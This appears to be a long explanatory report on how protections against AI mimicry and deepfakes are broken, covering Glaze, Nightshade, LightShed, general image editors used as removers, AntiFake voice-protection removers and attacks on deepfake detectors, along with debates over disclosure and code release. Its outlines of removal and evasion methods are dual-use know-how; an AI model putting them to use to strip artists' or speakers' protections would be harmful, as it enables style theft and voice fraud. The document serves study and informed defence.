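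Both groups' findings fit the view that flat, smooth styles are the easiest to attack. Voloshin's cartoons are flat and smooth, so the check on version 2.0 used a style that Glaze was likely to protect poorly. Glaze's changes are also most visible in these styles, so artists who use them get the least protection despite accepting the most damage to the look of their work. Many would accept that damage anyway because of "the devastating consequences if their styles are stolen", as someone quoted in UChicago CS's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry* put it.

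### Is imperfect protection worse than none?

The Glaze team's larger disagreement was with what it took to be the paper's message that nobody should develop or release protective tools that someone might later break, and that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". The paper says only that insecure tools *may* mislead artists into thinking it is safe to release their work, "putting them in a worse situation than if they had been more cautious". This concern applies to artists who would otherwise have held something back, so it isn't an argument against a tool whose users know its limits.

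The team's reading is understandable, though. Hönig and colleagues also write that the tools "only provide a false sense of security" and that protections "are broken from day one, and cannot improve over time". They want users to have exceptionally high confidence in a tool before the popular press promotes it, a standard few tools of this type could meet. An artist reading those lines might well conclude that she should uninstall Glaze.

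Whether an artist is right to rely on Glaze depends on what she would do without it. A mimic needs only about twenty pictures. An illustrator with two hundred unprotected paintings on her website has already supplied enough, so posting another ten with Glaze adds little to her risk even if the protection fails completely. Glaze might also discourage a careless copyist who wants her latest work. But if a painter has kept all the work in her new style offline and posts twenty pictures because she trusts Glaze, a successful attack lets a mimic copy that style, leaving her much worse off than if the tool had never existed.

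Neither group measured how many artists resemble the painter and how many resemble the illustrator. The Glaze team wrote that most or all artists today understand that they are in "an ongoing battle", but cited no survey. ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* provides some anecdotal support. Renato Roldan, a storyboard artist, runs his work through Glaze before uploading it and still posts less than he used to, because "we are super exposed now". Shawn Shan, the Glaze project's lead student, told the same reporter that artists shouldn't "blindly trust" the tools.

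The team defended imperfect tools by comparing Glaze to spam filters, firewalls and anti-virus scanners, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways past them. The comparison holds for future copyists, because many will not attempt an attack and a better version of Glaze can stop some of those who download an artist's work later. It fails for someone who already has the files. A painting that Glaze protected in 2023 becomes easier to copy as attacks improve, while an old spam message doesn't become more dangerous as spammers improve.

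The team answered that artists will update the program and treat their work again. Spawning measured about 20 minutes per picture on a powerful laptop, so an artist with 300 pictures would need around 100 hours of processing after each update. The rented server that Hönig and colleagues used took four minutes per picture, which would reduce the total to 20 hours. The lab also runs a free web version for people without a suitable computer, though they need an invitation. Many artists would do all this for an update they had reason to trust, but version 2.1 was more of a gamble because it had no published success rate.

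Despite their dispute, both sides expected attacks to continue and looked beyond perturbations for a lasting solution. Hönig and colleagues hoped for better non-technical protection, and Zhao told Scientific American that artists would need clearer copyright law and new legislation. The Glaze team argued that the tool was worth releasing because such laws take years and artists were already losing work. Jinghui Chen, one of the IMPRESS researchers, took a position between the two sides. He told ABC News that tools like Glaze will become "weaker and weaker" as AI improves, but he accepted them as a first step and thought that questioning their effectiveness would improve them.

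### What reached the artists

Artists can accept a known risk only if someone keeps them informed about it. The Glaze team promised to do its best to be transparent, and its website has a section on risks that describes both IMPRESS and noisy upscaling. But the section is incomplete, because it reports significant results for the upscaling attack only against version 1.1, although the team had confirmed some effect on version 2.0. In July 2026 it still listed only two known attacks and omitted LightShed, a 2025 removal method covered in the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*.

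Artists kept installing the software after the attack became public. Chicago magazine put downloads at more than five million for Glaze and two million for Nightshade in March 2025, and the combined total was still rising that June. These artists may have heard about noisy upscaling and decided that some protection was better than none, as the Glaze team would expect, or they may never have heard of it. The magazine's long profile of the lab, published nine months after the attack, said that Glaze "ensures the output looks completely different from the artist's style" but did not mention the attack. A reader who downloaded Glaze because of that sentence would have had to find the warning on the tool's website.

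## Two later attacks on image protection: restricted code and public code

LightShed, the removal method missing from the Glaze website's list of known attacks, became public in June 2025. Its developers published a paper but gave the program only to researchers who asked for it. In February 2026 another group showed that ordinary image-editing models could remove several kinds of protection, and made its code public. Murtuza Jadliwala, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at San Antonio, worked on both papers. Both groups warned that protective tools were giving people a false sense of security.

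### Nightshade and the value of being filtered out

LightShed's main results concern Nightshade, Glaze's sister tool. Nightshade alters pictures so that models trained on them draw the wrong subject, a technique security researchers call data poisoning.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) noted in *Nightshade* that earlier poisoning attacks typically needed poisoned samples to make up nearly 20% of the training data. Reaching that share seems hopeless when a model is trained on billions of pictures, so Nightshade targets individual prompts instead of the whole model, which sees far fewer pictures of any one thing. Suppose a collection holds a billion pictures, and 20,000 of them have captions about ravens. A fifth of the collection is 200 million pictures, while a fifth of the raven pictures is only 4,000, which a few hundred illustrators could supply.

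One treated picture does little for the artist who posts it, because Nightshade depends on many artists using it and on companies being unable to tell which scraped pictures are safe to train on. When Keegan (2023) asked Shawn Shan about possible countermeasures in *Meet Nightshade, a tool empowering artists to fight back against AI*, Shan thought companies might find ways to recognise treated pictures and leave them out of training. He said "we also win" in that case, because the company would be discarding pictures that artists didn't want it to use.

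This is a good answer if a company can detect the perturbation but can't remove it. A company that can do both will clean the picture and train on it, so the artist will gain nothing from using Nightshade.

### How LightShed works

Anyone can download Nightshade and run it on their own pictures, which gives them matching copies with and without the perturbation. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used public tools in this way to train a network on the traces those tools leave. Given a treated picture, the network estimates the perturbation, and the program subtracts that estimate from the picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used the publicly available Fawkes in much the same way.

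Keeping Glaze's source code closed does little to stop LightShed, which needs only the pictures a tool produces. The Chicago lab can't withhold those pictures without withholding the tool from artists.

In Foerster and colleagues' tests, LightShed flagged 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and no untreated ones. For a company with a large collection, the lack of false alarms may matter more than the high detection rate. If one picture in 100,000 has been treated, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary pictures will raise about a thousand false alarms for every real case. No finite test can show that the false alarm rate is exactly zero, but the result suggests that a company could clean the treated pictures and leave the rest alone. The researchers also reported that LightShed effectively removed Nightshade's perturbations, worked against Glaze, and could recognise the output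 of several tools with a single trained network.

### A public paper and a restricted program

The LightShed paper is free to read. Researchers have to email Hanna Foerster, the first author, to get the code, and the project's LightShed page limits access to research purposes. The team deposited its files in a public archive on 23 January 2025, five months before it announced the attack. Anyone can see the record, *Lightshed Artifact* (2025), but only approved users can open the files.

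A restriction like this withholds more for LightShed than it would have for noisy upscaling, which combines parts that were already public. Much of LightShed's value is in the trained network. Without the files, a misuser would have to produce the training pictures, build a similar network from the paper's description and train it.

The researchers presented publication as a warning to artists and an invitation to other scientists. "We must let creatives know that they are still at risk," Foerster told the University of Cambridge. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, who heads the security lab in Darmstadt where Foerster did the work as an intern, saw "a chance to co-evolve defenses". TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) called the attack a "wake-up call". In September the lab wrote more bluntly in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that Glaze and Nightshade "offer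 only a false sense of protection". On the project page and in the June statements, the researchers did not explain why they had restricted the code or mention giving the Chicago lab advance notice.

The Chicago lab had published detailed replies to IMPRESS and noisy upscaling, but in early November 2026 Glaze's home page had nothing comparable about LightShed. The lab still advertised version 2.1 there as including changes "to resist a new attack", meaning noisy upscaling, and promoted version 2.2's support for newer graphics cards. An artist reading the page could easily conclude that the lab had dealt with the latest attack. Shan's remark to Keegan about filtering partly answers LightShed's detection results, but it doesn't address removal.

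### Ordinary image editors as removers

Pleimling and colleagues used five general image models: four that are free to download and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4o. They gave each model a protected picture and a short instruction in plain English. In the main experiments, they did not train the models on protected pictures.

Their eight case studies covered six protection schemes, three of them watermarks, for which the results were more mixed. The other three have different purposes:

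- UnGANable protects photos of faces from an older kind of deepfake software. That software has to find a code from which its generator can reproduce the face before it can change the expression or features, and the perturbation misleads the search.
- SIREN adds a hidden coating to pictures. If someone trains a model on them, the coating should leave a trace in the model's output that the owner can use as evidence.
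- Mist, which Hönig and colleagues had also attacked, is meant to prevent style mimicry.

The table shows the results for these schemes. A more successful attack gives a higher figure for UnGANable and Mist but a lower one for SIREN.

| Scheme and measure | No attack | Earlier removal method | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnGANable: faces the software could reproduce | 0% | 63% (simple blurring) | 78% |
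| SIREN: tests that traced the training pictures | 100% | 59% (specialised watermark remover) | 2% |
| Mist: imitations with the right style in a classifier's top three guesses | 1% | 48% (INSIGHT, built to remove such protections) | 75% |

The UnGANable result is bad for the scheme, but it is only partly due to general models. Blurring the picture was enough to defeat the protection in most cases, so someone who wanted to misuse the picture could have done much the same without any recent AI model.

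The Mist result in the table has some of the weaknesses that the Glaze team criticised in the IMPRESS paper. The researchers used 19 paintings by Van Gogh, whose style base models have already learned, and scored the imitations with an automatic classifier. When only the classifier's top prediction counted, the general model's score fell from 75% to 4%. The result shows that the general model did better than INSIGHT, but not how much of Mist's protection it removed, because the comparison included no model trained on the unprotected paintings.

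### The comparison with LightShed

Pleimling and colleagues compared their method with LightShed and noisy upscaling on 100 pictures of cats protected with Mist. They cleaned the pictures with each method, then had an image model learn from five at a time and generate new cats. Twenty-one people judged pairs of the results. They found the cats made with GPT-4o's help a better match for the request than those made with LightShed or noisy upscaling in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the question.

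However, Mist gave the pictures little protection in this test. Without any attempt to remove it, judges rated the cats generated from unprotected pictures as more realistic in only 44% of pairs, although they always found them less noisy. When the comparison was with cats made using LightShed, judges preferred the cats from unprotected pictures about 90% of the time. The researchers concluded that LightShed had failed to remove Mist. LightShed may also have damaged the pictures, perhaps partly because the researchers ran it at a smaller image size than usual.

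GPT-4o also improved the pictures as it cleaned them. In more than 80% of pairs, judges rated cats generated from its cleaned pictures as more fitting than those generated from unprotected originals. This helps someone who wants a convincing cat, but a mimic wants to copy an artist's style, and a model that repaints the picture may replace some of that style. The Glaze team had raised the same objection to noisy upscaling, and tests on pictures of cats can't resolve it.

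The researchers did not test Glaze or Nightshade. Their evidence that a general model outperforms LightShed comes from one other tool and one subject, which is too little to show that general models can replace LightShed against the tools most artists use.

A smaller experiment with UnGANable gives better evidence about specialised removers in general. The researchers trained one of their general models on 5,000 pictures, each with and without the protection, much as LightShed's developers had trained their network. This raised the share of faces the deepfake software could reproduce from 64% to 70%, but a newer general model reached 78% without that training. If the same is true of other protections, a specialised remover may offer an advantage only until better general models arrive.

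### An attempt at a resistant protection

Pleimling and colleagues also tried to repair two of the schemes. One of them, UnGANable, normally computes its perturbation in many small steps. They ran a general model on the picture after each step, so the next step could make up for what the model had removed. They tried this on 17 pictures whose protection they had already defeated, and the new protection survived the attack on only three.

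A score that should have risen throughout the calculation stopped improving after four steps, and the final images looked worse than with ordinary UnGANable. The researchers had used one of their weaker removers because the stronger ones were incompatible with UnGANable's older software.

SIREN did worse. When the researchers included a remover in its training, the share of successful traces fell from 99% to zero. Part of the fall may be because they tested the new coating with a detector trained for the ordinary one. But they also found that the training had gone wrong.

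Both attempts came from a group that specialised in attacks, and a scheme's own makers might do better with more time. Pleimling and colleagues saw some promise in hiding perturbations in a picture's broad, smooth variations instead of its fine detail, since general models tend to rebuild the detail. Still, the most obvious repair failed, so a tool maker that is told about this attack can't simply add the remover to its tests and issue an update.

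### Notice to six tool makers, and code for everyone

Pleimling and colleagues wrote in an appendix on ethics that they had told the makers of all six schemes about their findings before submitting the paper. They reported no replies. They released their code and data "after verifying that their release poses no safety concerns", but did not describe what they had checked.

Coordinated disclosure is hard to apply to an attack this general. The researchers counted more than 30 papers on protecting images with perturbations at leading venues since 2024, and their method might work against many of those schemes. They did not notify the Glaze and Nightshade team, presumably because they had not tested its tools, but users of those tools have as much reason to worry as anyone.

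Releasing the code probably gave misusers little extra help. The attack is to give a picture to a widely available model with a simple request, and anyone who has read a summary of the paper can try it. Editing with GPT-4o cost the researchers about $73 for the whole study. The code is more useful to other researchers, who need to reproduce the measurements and run the same test on new protections. The finding that general models can remove protections was much more useful to misusers than the code, and the researchers couldn't warn anyone without revealing that finding.

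OpenAI could in principle refuse requests to remove protection from a picture. In one of the case studies, its filters blocked nine of 100 harmless pictures as unsafe. But nobody can add such a filter to the copies of open models that people already have on their computers.

### Publishing a failure without an attack

*IPV-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, first released in March 2026 and later revised) examines whether existing protections interfere with image-to-video models, which turn a single photo into a moving clip. It introduces no new attack. Someone could use such a model to make a stranger's portrait appear to smile or speak.

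They applied five protection methods to 500 pictures of faces, artworks, landscapes, objects and animals, limiting each method to the same maximum change. They then generated more than 22,000 videos with four models. A standard score D measures how far one set of videos differs from another. Even two samples of videos made from unprotected pictures differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers credited a method with an effect only if

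D(protected, unprotected) > 95th percentile of D(unprotected sample A, unprotected sample B)

with the percentile taken over many random pairs of samples.

Only four of the 20 combinations of method and model passed. Two of them used Mist, but it also did the most visible damage to the pictures. Random noise of the same maximum strength also passed on two models. No method had a measurable effect on Seedance, the only commercial service tested. Three of the five methods, including Mist, came from work on still images, so their failure against video doesn't show that they fail at their original purpose. A person who has treated her photos would still want to know that someone can animate them.

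Li and colleagues also tested whether protection survived compression, added noise and video re-encoding, which can happen to a picture on a sharing platform without anyone attacking it. They used the three open models and 150 pictures that produced a lot of movement. Only three of 15 combinations had a measurable effect before processing, and one of those lost it under all three kinds. By the paper's own figures, the other two stayed above the threshold, so the abstract overstates the result when it says simple processing breaks "the few effective cases".

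In their ethics statement, Li and colleagues acknowledged that misusers could take the results as confirmation that current protections are easy to bypass. They judged publication worthwhile anyway because users and platforms overestimate these protections, and because nobody can build a better defence without knowing how far they fall short. They also recognised that their benchmark could make it easier to test ways around a protection, and said they would release the evaluation code and information about the pictures but not a ready-made system for misuse.

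This statement understates their case for publishing. Someone who wants to animate a protected portrait can try it and see at once whether the video looks right. The person in the portrait never sees that the protection failed. A published test therefore gives her information that someone misusing the portrait could already get in a few minutes.

The researchers cited no survey showing that users overestimate these tools, but advice that would encourage this is easy to find. In October 2026, SugarRhi~ (2026), in *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE*, recommended Nightshade for artists and PhotoGuard "for protecting photos from AI manipulation", without mentioning any attack on either. The post had 207 likes and 132 reshares within days. Li and colleagues tested PhotoGuard among other methods and found that it had no measurable effect on any of the four video models.

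### What restricting LightShed achieved

About eight months passed between the announcement of LightShed and the paper on general models. Misusers already had other options then. The code for noisy upscaling had been public since 2024, and ChatGPT's image mode, which uses GPT-4o, had been available since March 2025. But nobody had yet shown publicly how well general models could remove protection, so a ready-made program from the LightShed team could still have helped misusers.

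Restricting LightShed's code would have made the least difference to large AI companies, the main opponents Nightshade was built for. Their engineers could read the paper, run Nightshade on a collection of pictures and train their own network. The restriction might have added some weeks to that work. An individual who wanted to copy one illustrator's style had more to gain from a finished program, especially if noisy upscaling gave poor results against a newer version of Glaze. The restriction probably protected some artists from such copyists, but no one has measured how many people would have used LightShed or how good their imitations would have been.

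Artists lost little by not having the code. They learned about the weakness from the paper and the universities' statements, and most couldn't have used the code. The restriction also didn't prevent all outside testing, since Pleimling and colleagues obtained a trained version of LightShed for their comparison. But Jadliwala was on their team, so their access doesn't show how easily a tool maker or an unconnected researcher could get one.

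Now that general models can remove some protections, keeping LightShed restricted does little for people who use Mist, assuming that the results with cats carry over to art. The restriction may still help users of Glaze and Nightshade, at least until someone tests general models on those tools. LightShed can also identify the treated pictures in a large collection, which a general remover can't do. A company without a detector would have to clean every picture, including many that didn't need it, and the process would alter those too. At a tenth of a cent per picture, cleaning a billion pictures would cost a million dollars. A large company could avoid that expense by training its own detector, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did for Fawkes and LowKey. A small group building a model on scraped art might not have the skill or time to do that, so the restriction could still be an obstacle.

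## AntiFake and the removal of voice-cloning protection

Researchers had to apply for LightShed's code, but another group made its tool for removing voice protection freely available. The tool's main target was AntiFake, which alters a recording so that clones made from it sound like someone else. Ning Zhang, whose lab built AntiFake, said in MPR News' *Worried about AI hijacking your voice for a deepfake?* (2023) that Glaze inspired it.

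A cloning program needs words to speak and a description of the voice that should speak them. It gets the description by converting a few seconds of recorded speech into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, looked for a change δ to the recording x that solves

maximise D( g(x + δ), g(x) ) − α · M(δ)

where g is the conversion into an embedding, D is the distance between two embeddings, M measures how audible the change is, and α sets how much that counts. Pushing the embedding too far can make the clone come out silent or as a whistle, which would alert the attacker. The program therefore normally steers it towards another real speaker, whom the user helps choose by rating how different five voices sound from her own.

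Like LowKey, AntiFake works against several models at once, here four converters. Yu and colleagues picked 600 convincing clones that had fooled automatic voice checks. When they remade the clones from recordings treated with AntiFake, over 95% failed the checks.

They also tried to remove the protection with four simple kinds of audio processing. Filtering out some frequencies weakened it most, but the resulting clones sounded blurred and none passed a voice check. They concluded that attackers face a fundamental trade-off, because processing strong enough to remove the protection would also ruin the voice. They warned, however, that more advanced purification might appear later.

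### Who would use it, and how many do

Yu and colleagues had four kinds of misuse in mind: financial scams, posing as a colleague to obtain passwords or other secrets, making a well-known person appear to say false or hateful things, and getting past the voice checks that some banks use. In a 2019 scam, a fraudster imitated the voice of a chief executive's boss and obtained $243,000. Their project page also mentions companies that copy voice actors' work.

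AntiFake couldn't have prevented some of the best-known frauds. *VocalBridge* (Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala, 2026) describes a scam, uncovered by Italian authorities in February 2025, in which criminals cloned the defence minister's voice and persuaded an entrepreneur to send nearly €1 million abroad. Recordings of a minister are easy to find, and Zhang told MPR News that AntiFake won't protect people whose voices are already widely available online. The tool suits someone who has few recordings online and can treat every new one before posting it.

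Few people seem to use the program. WUSTL-CSPL's *AntiFake* (2023), the lab's public release, is research code that users run by typing commands, rather than the app or web version Zhang had described. By default, it uses only three of the four converters to save computing power. In the lab's tests, leaving one out reduced the protection rate against the commercial service ElevenLabs from 98% to 91 or 92%. Against an open-source cloning program, one combination of three reduced the rate from 99% to 25%. Someone who installed AntiFake because of the 95% figure might therefore have had much less protection than they expected.

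In February 2025, *AntiFake* (2025), a technology listing from Washington University in St. Louis, still described the program's research stage as tests with 24 participants. The lab's related project, DeFake, was a proposal when it shared a $35,000 prize from the FTC. No one has published a count of AntiFake's users, but it probably has far fewer than Glaze, which millions of people have downloaded.

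An attack on a prototype exposes few people, whereas an attack on a tool with millions of users exposes recordings they have already posted and requires a warning that reaches all of them. The warning about a prototype matters most to whoever is deciding whether to turn it into a product. Yu and colleagues suggested that platforms could treat speech before sharing it. If a large platform did that and told its users they were safe, many people would quickly gain a false sense of security, so it is best to publish a weakness before then.

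### What the removal test found

Fan and colleagues tested AntiFake alongside two similar tools. AttackVC, an early method from 2021, targets particular cloning programs. VoiceGuard, from 2023, uses a model of human hearing to hide its changes. The imagined attacker can't record the speaker directly and doesn't know which protection a recording carries, but might suspect that something is wrong after hearing odd noises in it or getting a poor clone.

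The researchers took five sentences from each of 25 speakers and ran them through six cloning systems, which gave 750 clones. They kept the 739 that fooled at least one of two speaker verification systems. They then made the clones again from protected recordings, and from protected recordings that they had first cleaned. Their measure was

speaker verification accuracy = clones accepted as the real speaker / clones tested

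The name can mislead because a high figure means the clones fooled the system. The table gives the average for each of the two verification systems.

| Protection | No removal | Best earlier removal method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15% / 16% | 40% / 45% | 66% / 76% |
| AttackVC | 11% / 11% | 73% / 78% | 75% / 86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% / 4% | 66% / 71% | 72% / 83% |

AntiFake's 16% averages very different results. At most 6% of clones passed when they were made with the four cloning systems whose converters AntiFake was built around. Between 33 and 46% passed when they were made with OpenVoice and SeedVC, which use other converters, even though nobody had tried to remove the protection. The researchers couldn't get AttackVC or VoiceGuard to work against SeedVC, even with full knowledge of how SeedVC worked, and left those combinations out of the averages. As with Fawkes,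 someone misusing the technology could get past much of the protection just by switching to a newer model.

The earlier removal method in the table, AudioPure, adds noise to a recording and has a model regenerate the speech, much as some attacks on Glaze do with pictures, but the result sounds muffled. Fan and colleagues used a similar first step, then added a second model to restore the lost detail. They guided the second model with a transcript, since the perturbation disguises who is speaking but hardly affects the words. They trained it on ordinary speech before and after cleaning, so unlike LightShed's developers, they needed no protected examples. Keeping both the protection program and its output secret would therefore not have stopped them.

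Removing the protection is also faster than adding it. AntiFake took more than three minutes to protect a clip on a powerful graphics card, while the new method would take about seven seconds to remove the protection from a five-second clip on a similar card.

Since a phone scam only has to fool a person, the researchers also ran a listening test in which 20 people each heard 40 pairs of recordings, one original and one clone, and judged whether the speaker was the same. Clones from cleaned recordings sounded more like the speaker to them than clones from protected ones, and the new cleaning method did better than the earlier ones. The pairs came from a random mix of protections and cloning systems, so the test doesn't show how well AntiFake in particular holds up when people judge the clones.

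Fan and colleagues then recomputed AttackVC's perturbation to survive their remover, assuming the defender knew exactly how the remover worked. One verification system still accepted more than 80% of the clones. This evidence is limited, because they tested only AttackVC, not AntiFake, and used only one cloning system. They also had to approximate the calculation, because the exact version needs too much memory. They note that other researchers have got around similar problems with images, and that some of those techniques might work for speech.

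### What the researchers released and why

In their impact statement, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could use the method to clone voices "more effectively for fraudulent or harmful purposes". They justify the work by saying that knowing the weaknesses can help people build better protections, and they call for regulation and public awareness. They don't mention telling the makers of the three tools before publishing.

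The statement also doesn't discuss how much to release. Fan and colleagues posted their complete training and testing code and their trained models, which anyone can download without applying for access. They also released code for testing redesigned protections, which is mainly useful to defenders. The trained models are the most useful part for someone who wants to misuse the work, because they save the effort of collecting speech and training a remover.

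The AntiFake team does not appear to have published a reply. Neither its project page nor its code page mentions the attack. In 2023, Zhang told Washington University in St. Louis that the strategy "will continue to be effective", even if the engineering details had to change.

### Showing failure and building the best attack

Fan and colleagues showed that three voice-protection tools fail and, separately, built a stronger attack on them. To show the failure, they used AudioPure, a method other researchers had already published. About two thirds or more of the clones got past AttackVC and VoiceGuard, and 40 to 45% got past AntiFake. These results were enough to warn people not to rely on any of the tools. The new attack raised the share of clones that got past AntiFake by 26 to 31 percentage points, but raised the shares for the other two by only 2 to 12.

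A fraudster may not need the extra points. Suppose a bank's phone line allows three attempts and each clone has a 45% chance of passing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.45)³ ≈ 83%

With the new method's 76% success rate, the chance would be about 99%, and with AntiFake left in place, about 41%. The real chances would be lower, because clones of one person's voice tend to succeed or fail together. Still, a customer who learned that the older method worked nearly half the time would have had good reason to stop trusting the protection.

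There was a scientific reason to develop a stronger attack, though. Yu and colleagues had argued that removing the protection would ruin the voice, and AudioPure's muffled output gave that argument some support. The new method undermined the argument, because clones from recordings it had cleaned scored 3.36 on an automatic five-point scale of naturalness, close to the 3.42 for clones from unprotected speech. Without this result, tool makers might have kept assuming that attackers couldn't remove the protection without ruining the voice.

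That is a better reason to build the stronger attack than to give it to everyone. Fan and colleagues could have published the measurements and audio samples and shared the trained models with people developing protections. Hönig and colleagues, by contrast, had made their case against Glaze without looking for the strongest possible attack.

Researchers may not need to invent a new attack to show that a protection fails. *SafeSpeech* (2025) claimed that its newer protection could "resist the strength of various adaptive attackers". For *SpeechShield* (2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a cloning program on one speaker's recordings, protected with SafeSpeech, AntiFake or a third method. Two of the protections failed to prevent a good clone even before any attempt to remove them. With the other, the clone got 91% of its words wrong, but an ordinary noise remover reduced that to 32%. The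 researchers were promoting their own tool and tested only one speaker, and AntiFake's makers had designed it to prevent cloning from a short sample, without such training. But anyone can repeat a test like this on more speakers.

### Stronger removers and newer protections

Abbasihafshejani and colleagues, including Jadliwala from the LightShed team, published a second purpose-built remover in January 2026. They argued that existing methods left some of the perturbation behind and that some needed a transcript. Their remover doesn't need a transcript, but an attacker has to train it on protected and unprotected recordings of other people.

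They tested it on five protections and six cloning systems. According to Help Net Security's *Voice cloning defenses are easier to undo than expected*, cleaning led the verification system to accept, on average, between 28 and 45% of the samples it had first rejected. Those figures exclude samples that were accepted before cleaning, so they can't be compared directly with the 76% for the earlier attack. Protections that adapted to the remover did not reliably stop it.

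By then, Fan and colleagues had shown that purpose-built methods could remove the protection, so there was less to warn users about. The new study added evidence about more protections, which would matter to anyone choosing between them. Not needing a transcript mostly makes the attacker's work easier.

Developers of other tools have used the first remover. *TTS-Guard* (2026), which presents a way to prove who owns a speech model, reports that the remover cut AntiFake's protection rate from 97% to 41%. This gives the original finding some independent support, although the comparison also made TTS-Guard's own method look good. Tests with weaker removers still appear. *MUTE* (November 2026), which aims to stop people from using a voice recording to animate a face, describes its protection as stable after cleaning with WavePurifier, among other methods. In Fan and colleagues' tests, WavePurifier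 got only about 40% of clones past verification, compared with 71 to 82% for their own method, so surviving WavePurifier is weak evidence that a protection would stop a determined attacker.

Some researchers no longer try to make the protection inaudible. *SceneGuard* (2025) adds audible background sound that fits the scene, on the grounds that ordinary compression or noise removal can greatly weaken changes people can't hear. This might suit a reporter speaking from a busy street, but a voice actor selling clean recordings would probably not accept it.

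Others defend imperfect protection because it makes attacks take more effort. *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) addresses a related problem, how to keep people from identifying the speaker in a disguised recording. In its tests, one purification method removed almost all the effect of weaker perturbations, but the paper argues that having to purify at all still adds work for an attacker. That argument also strengthens the case for withholding a finished remover, since a trained model that anyone can download eliminates much of the remaining work.

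## Deepfake detectors: who may test them and see the results

A voice-protection tool has to be in place before a fraudster finds the recording, but people use a deepfake detector later, when they have received a suspicious call, photo or video and have to decide whether to believe it.

Most detectors are neural networks. Developers show the network large numbers of real and fake files and adjust it until the fakes get higher scores. Some detectors look for errors a person could notice, such as unnatural blinking, but many rely on faint traces that generators leave in the pixels or the sound. For a video, the software may score a sample of frames and combine the results. It may cut a long recording into pieces a few seconds long. The detector outputs a score, often between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. If the threshold is 0.5, a photo that scores 0.6 counts as fake.

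Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. Researchers therefore often report a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, called AUC:

AUC = probability that a random fake scores higher than a random genuine file

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfectly separating real from fake gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still give bad verdicts if its seller sets the threshold in the wrong place.

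### What a wrong verdict costs

A detector can pass a fake as genuine (a false negative) or flag a genuine file as fake (a false positive). For the woman in a fabricated sexual video, the false negative is the error that harms her, because people sharing the video can cite the detector's score as proof that it is real. Either error can harm a journalist, who may publish a fake or drop a true story.

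For someone who filmed a beating and is accused of faking it, the danger is a false positive, where a detector labels real footage fake. *Our Work on AI*, an overview by the human rights group WITNESS, lists the case of an Indian politician who called scandalous audio clips deepfakes. Reporters then had the clips tested.

How much a positive result should count against the accused depends on how common fakes are among the files being checked:

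P(fake, given a flag) = r·b / ( r·b + f·(1 − b) )

Here b is the share of files that are fake, r is the share of fakes the detector flags, and f is the share of genuine files it flags. Suppose r is 90% and f is 5%. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, the forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. If b is also one half, 95% of flagged files are fake. If a rights group's archive contains one fake in a hundred, only 15% of flagged files are fake.

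### The attacks of 2020

In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google, and Farid showed how fragile detectors could be under deliberate attack. They attacked a new detector that seemed unusually good, with an AUC of about 0.95. Its makers had trained it on pictures from one generator, but it also recognised the output of ten others, and compression and blurring hardly affected it.

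Carlini and Farid had full access to the detector, so they could calculate which tiny changes to a fake would lower its score most. The detector's AUC fell to 0.0005, meaning that practically every altered fake scored as more genuine than a real photo. Fawkes and Glaze use the same technique against other kinds of model.

They then assumed that the forger couldn't see inside the detector. They trained a weaker detector and used it to calculate the changes. Networks trained for the same task tend to rely on similar cues, so many of the changes also worked on the original detector. Its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.22, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

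The attack could also make real photos look fake to the detector, though less easily. Fooling it on half the real photos took changes to almost 7% of their pixels, compared with minimal changes to 1% for half the fakes. Someone who wanted to discredit the film of the beating could circulate an altered copy and invite everyone to test it.

Many forgers wouldn't need any of this. A 17-year-old student had recently invented a congressional candidate, given him an AI-made portrait and got Twitter to verify the account. Any convincing face would have worked, so a forger in that position could keep uploading new portraits until one passed. If a detector catches 90% of them, getting one through will take about 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 attempts.

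Carlini and Farid published their method and results but kept their code private to make the attacks at least slightly harder to reuse. They thanked the makers of the two detectors they attacked for help in running them, so the people best placed to respond knew about the work. They argued for publishing because detectors can create false security. A fake profile picture that passes a detector is more credible than it would be if there were no detector. They still thought a detector that could be beaten was worth having, because it would have made the student's prank harder.

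### How detectors do now

Image generators have changed a lot since 2020, so those figures don't apply to today's products. Most recent evaluations test whether detectors recognise the fakes that people actually post, rather than files designed to fool a particular detector.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free detection site, had flagged as suspicious. The AUC of open-source detectors was 45 to 50% lower on this material than on the older collections their makers had used. The best commercial detectors reached an accuracy of 82% on images, 78% on video and 89% on audio. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. Of the images that the best commercial detector flagged,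 99% were fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes.

Two later evaluations named the companies. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues at Purdue University, 2025) tested nine commercial tools on political images from social media and three on videos. Several companies advertised accuracy above 98 or 99%, but four of the tools scored below 65% on the images. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five products on 100 images picked to be difficult, many of them small and heavily compressed. The table compares the results.

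| Detector | Political images: fakes missed | Difficult images: fakes missed | Difficult images: genuine ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | not tested | 1.3% | 3 of 21 |
| Reality Defender | 5.5% | 16.5% | 2 of 21 |
| TruthScan | not tested | 64.6% | 0 of 21 |
| Hive | 18.5% | 69.6% | 0 of 21 |
| Sightengine | not tested | 74.7% | 0 of 21 |

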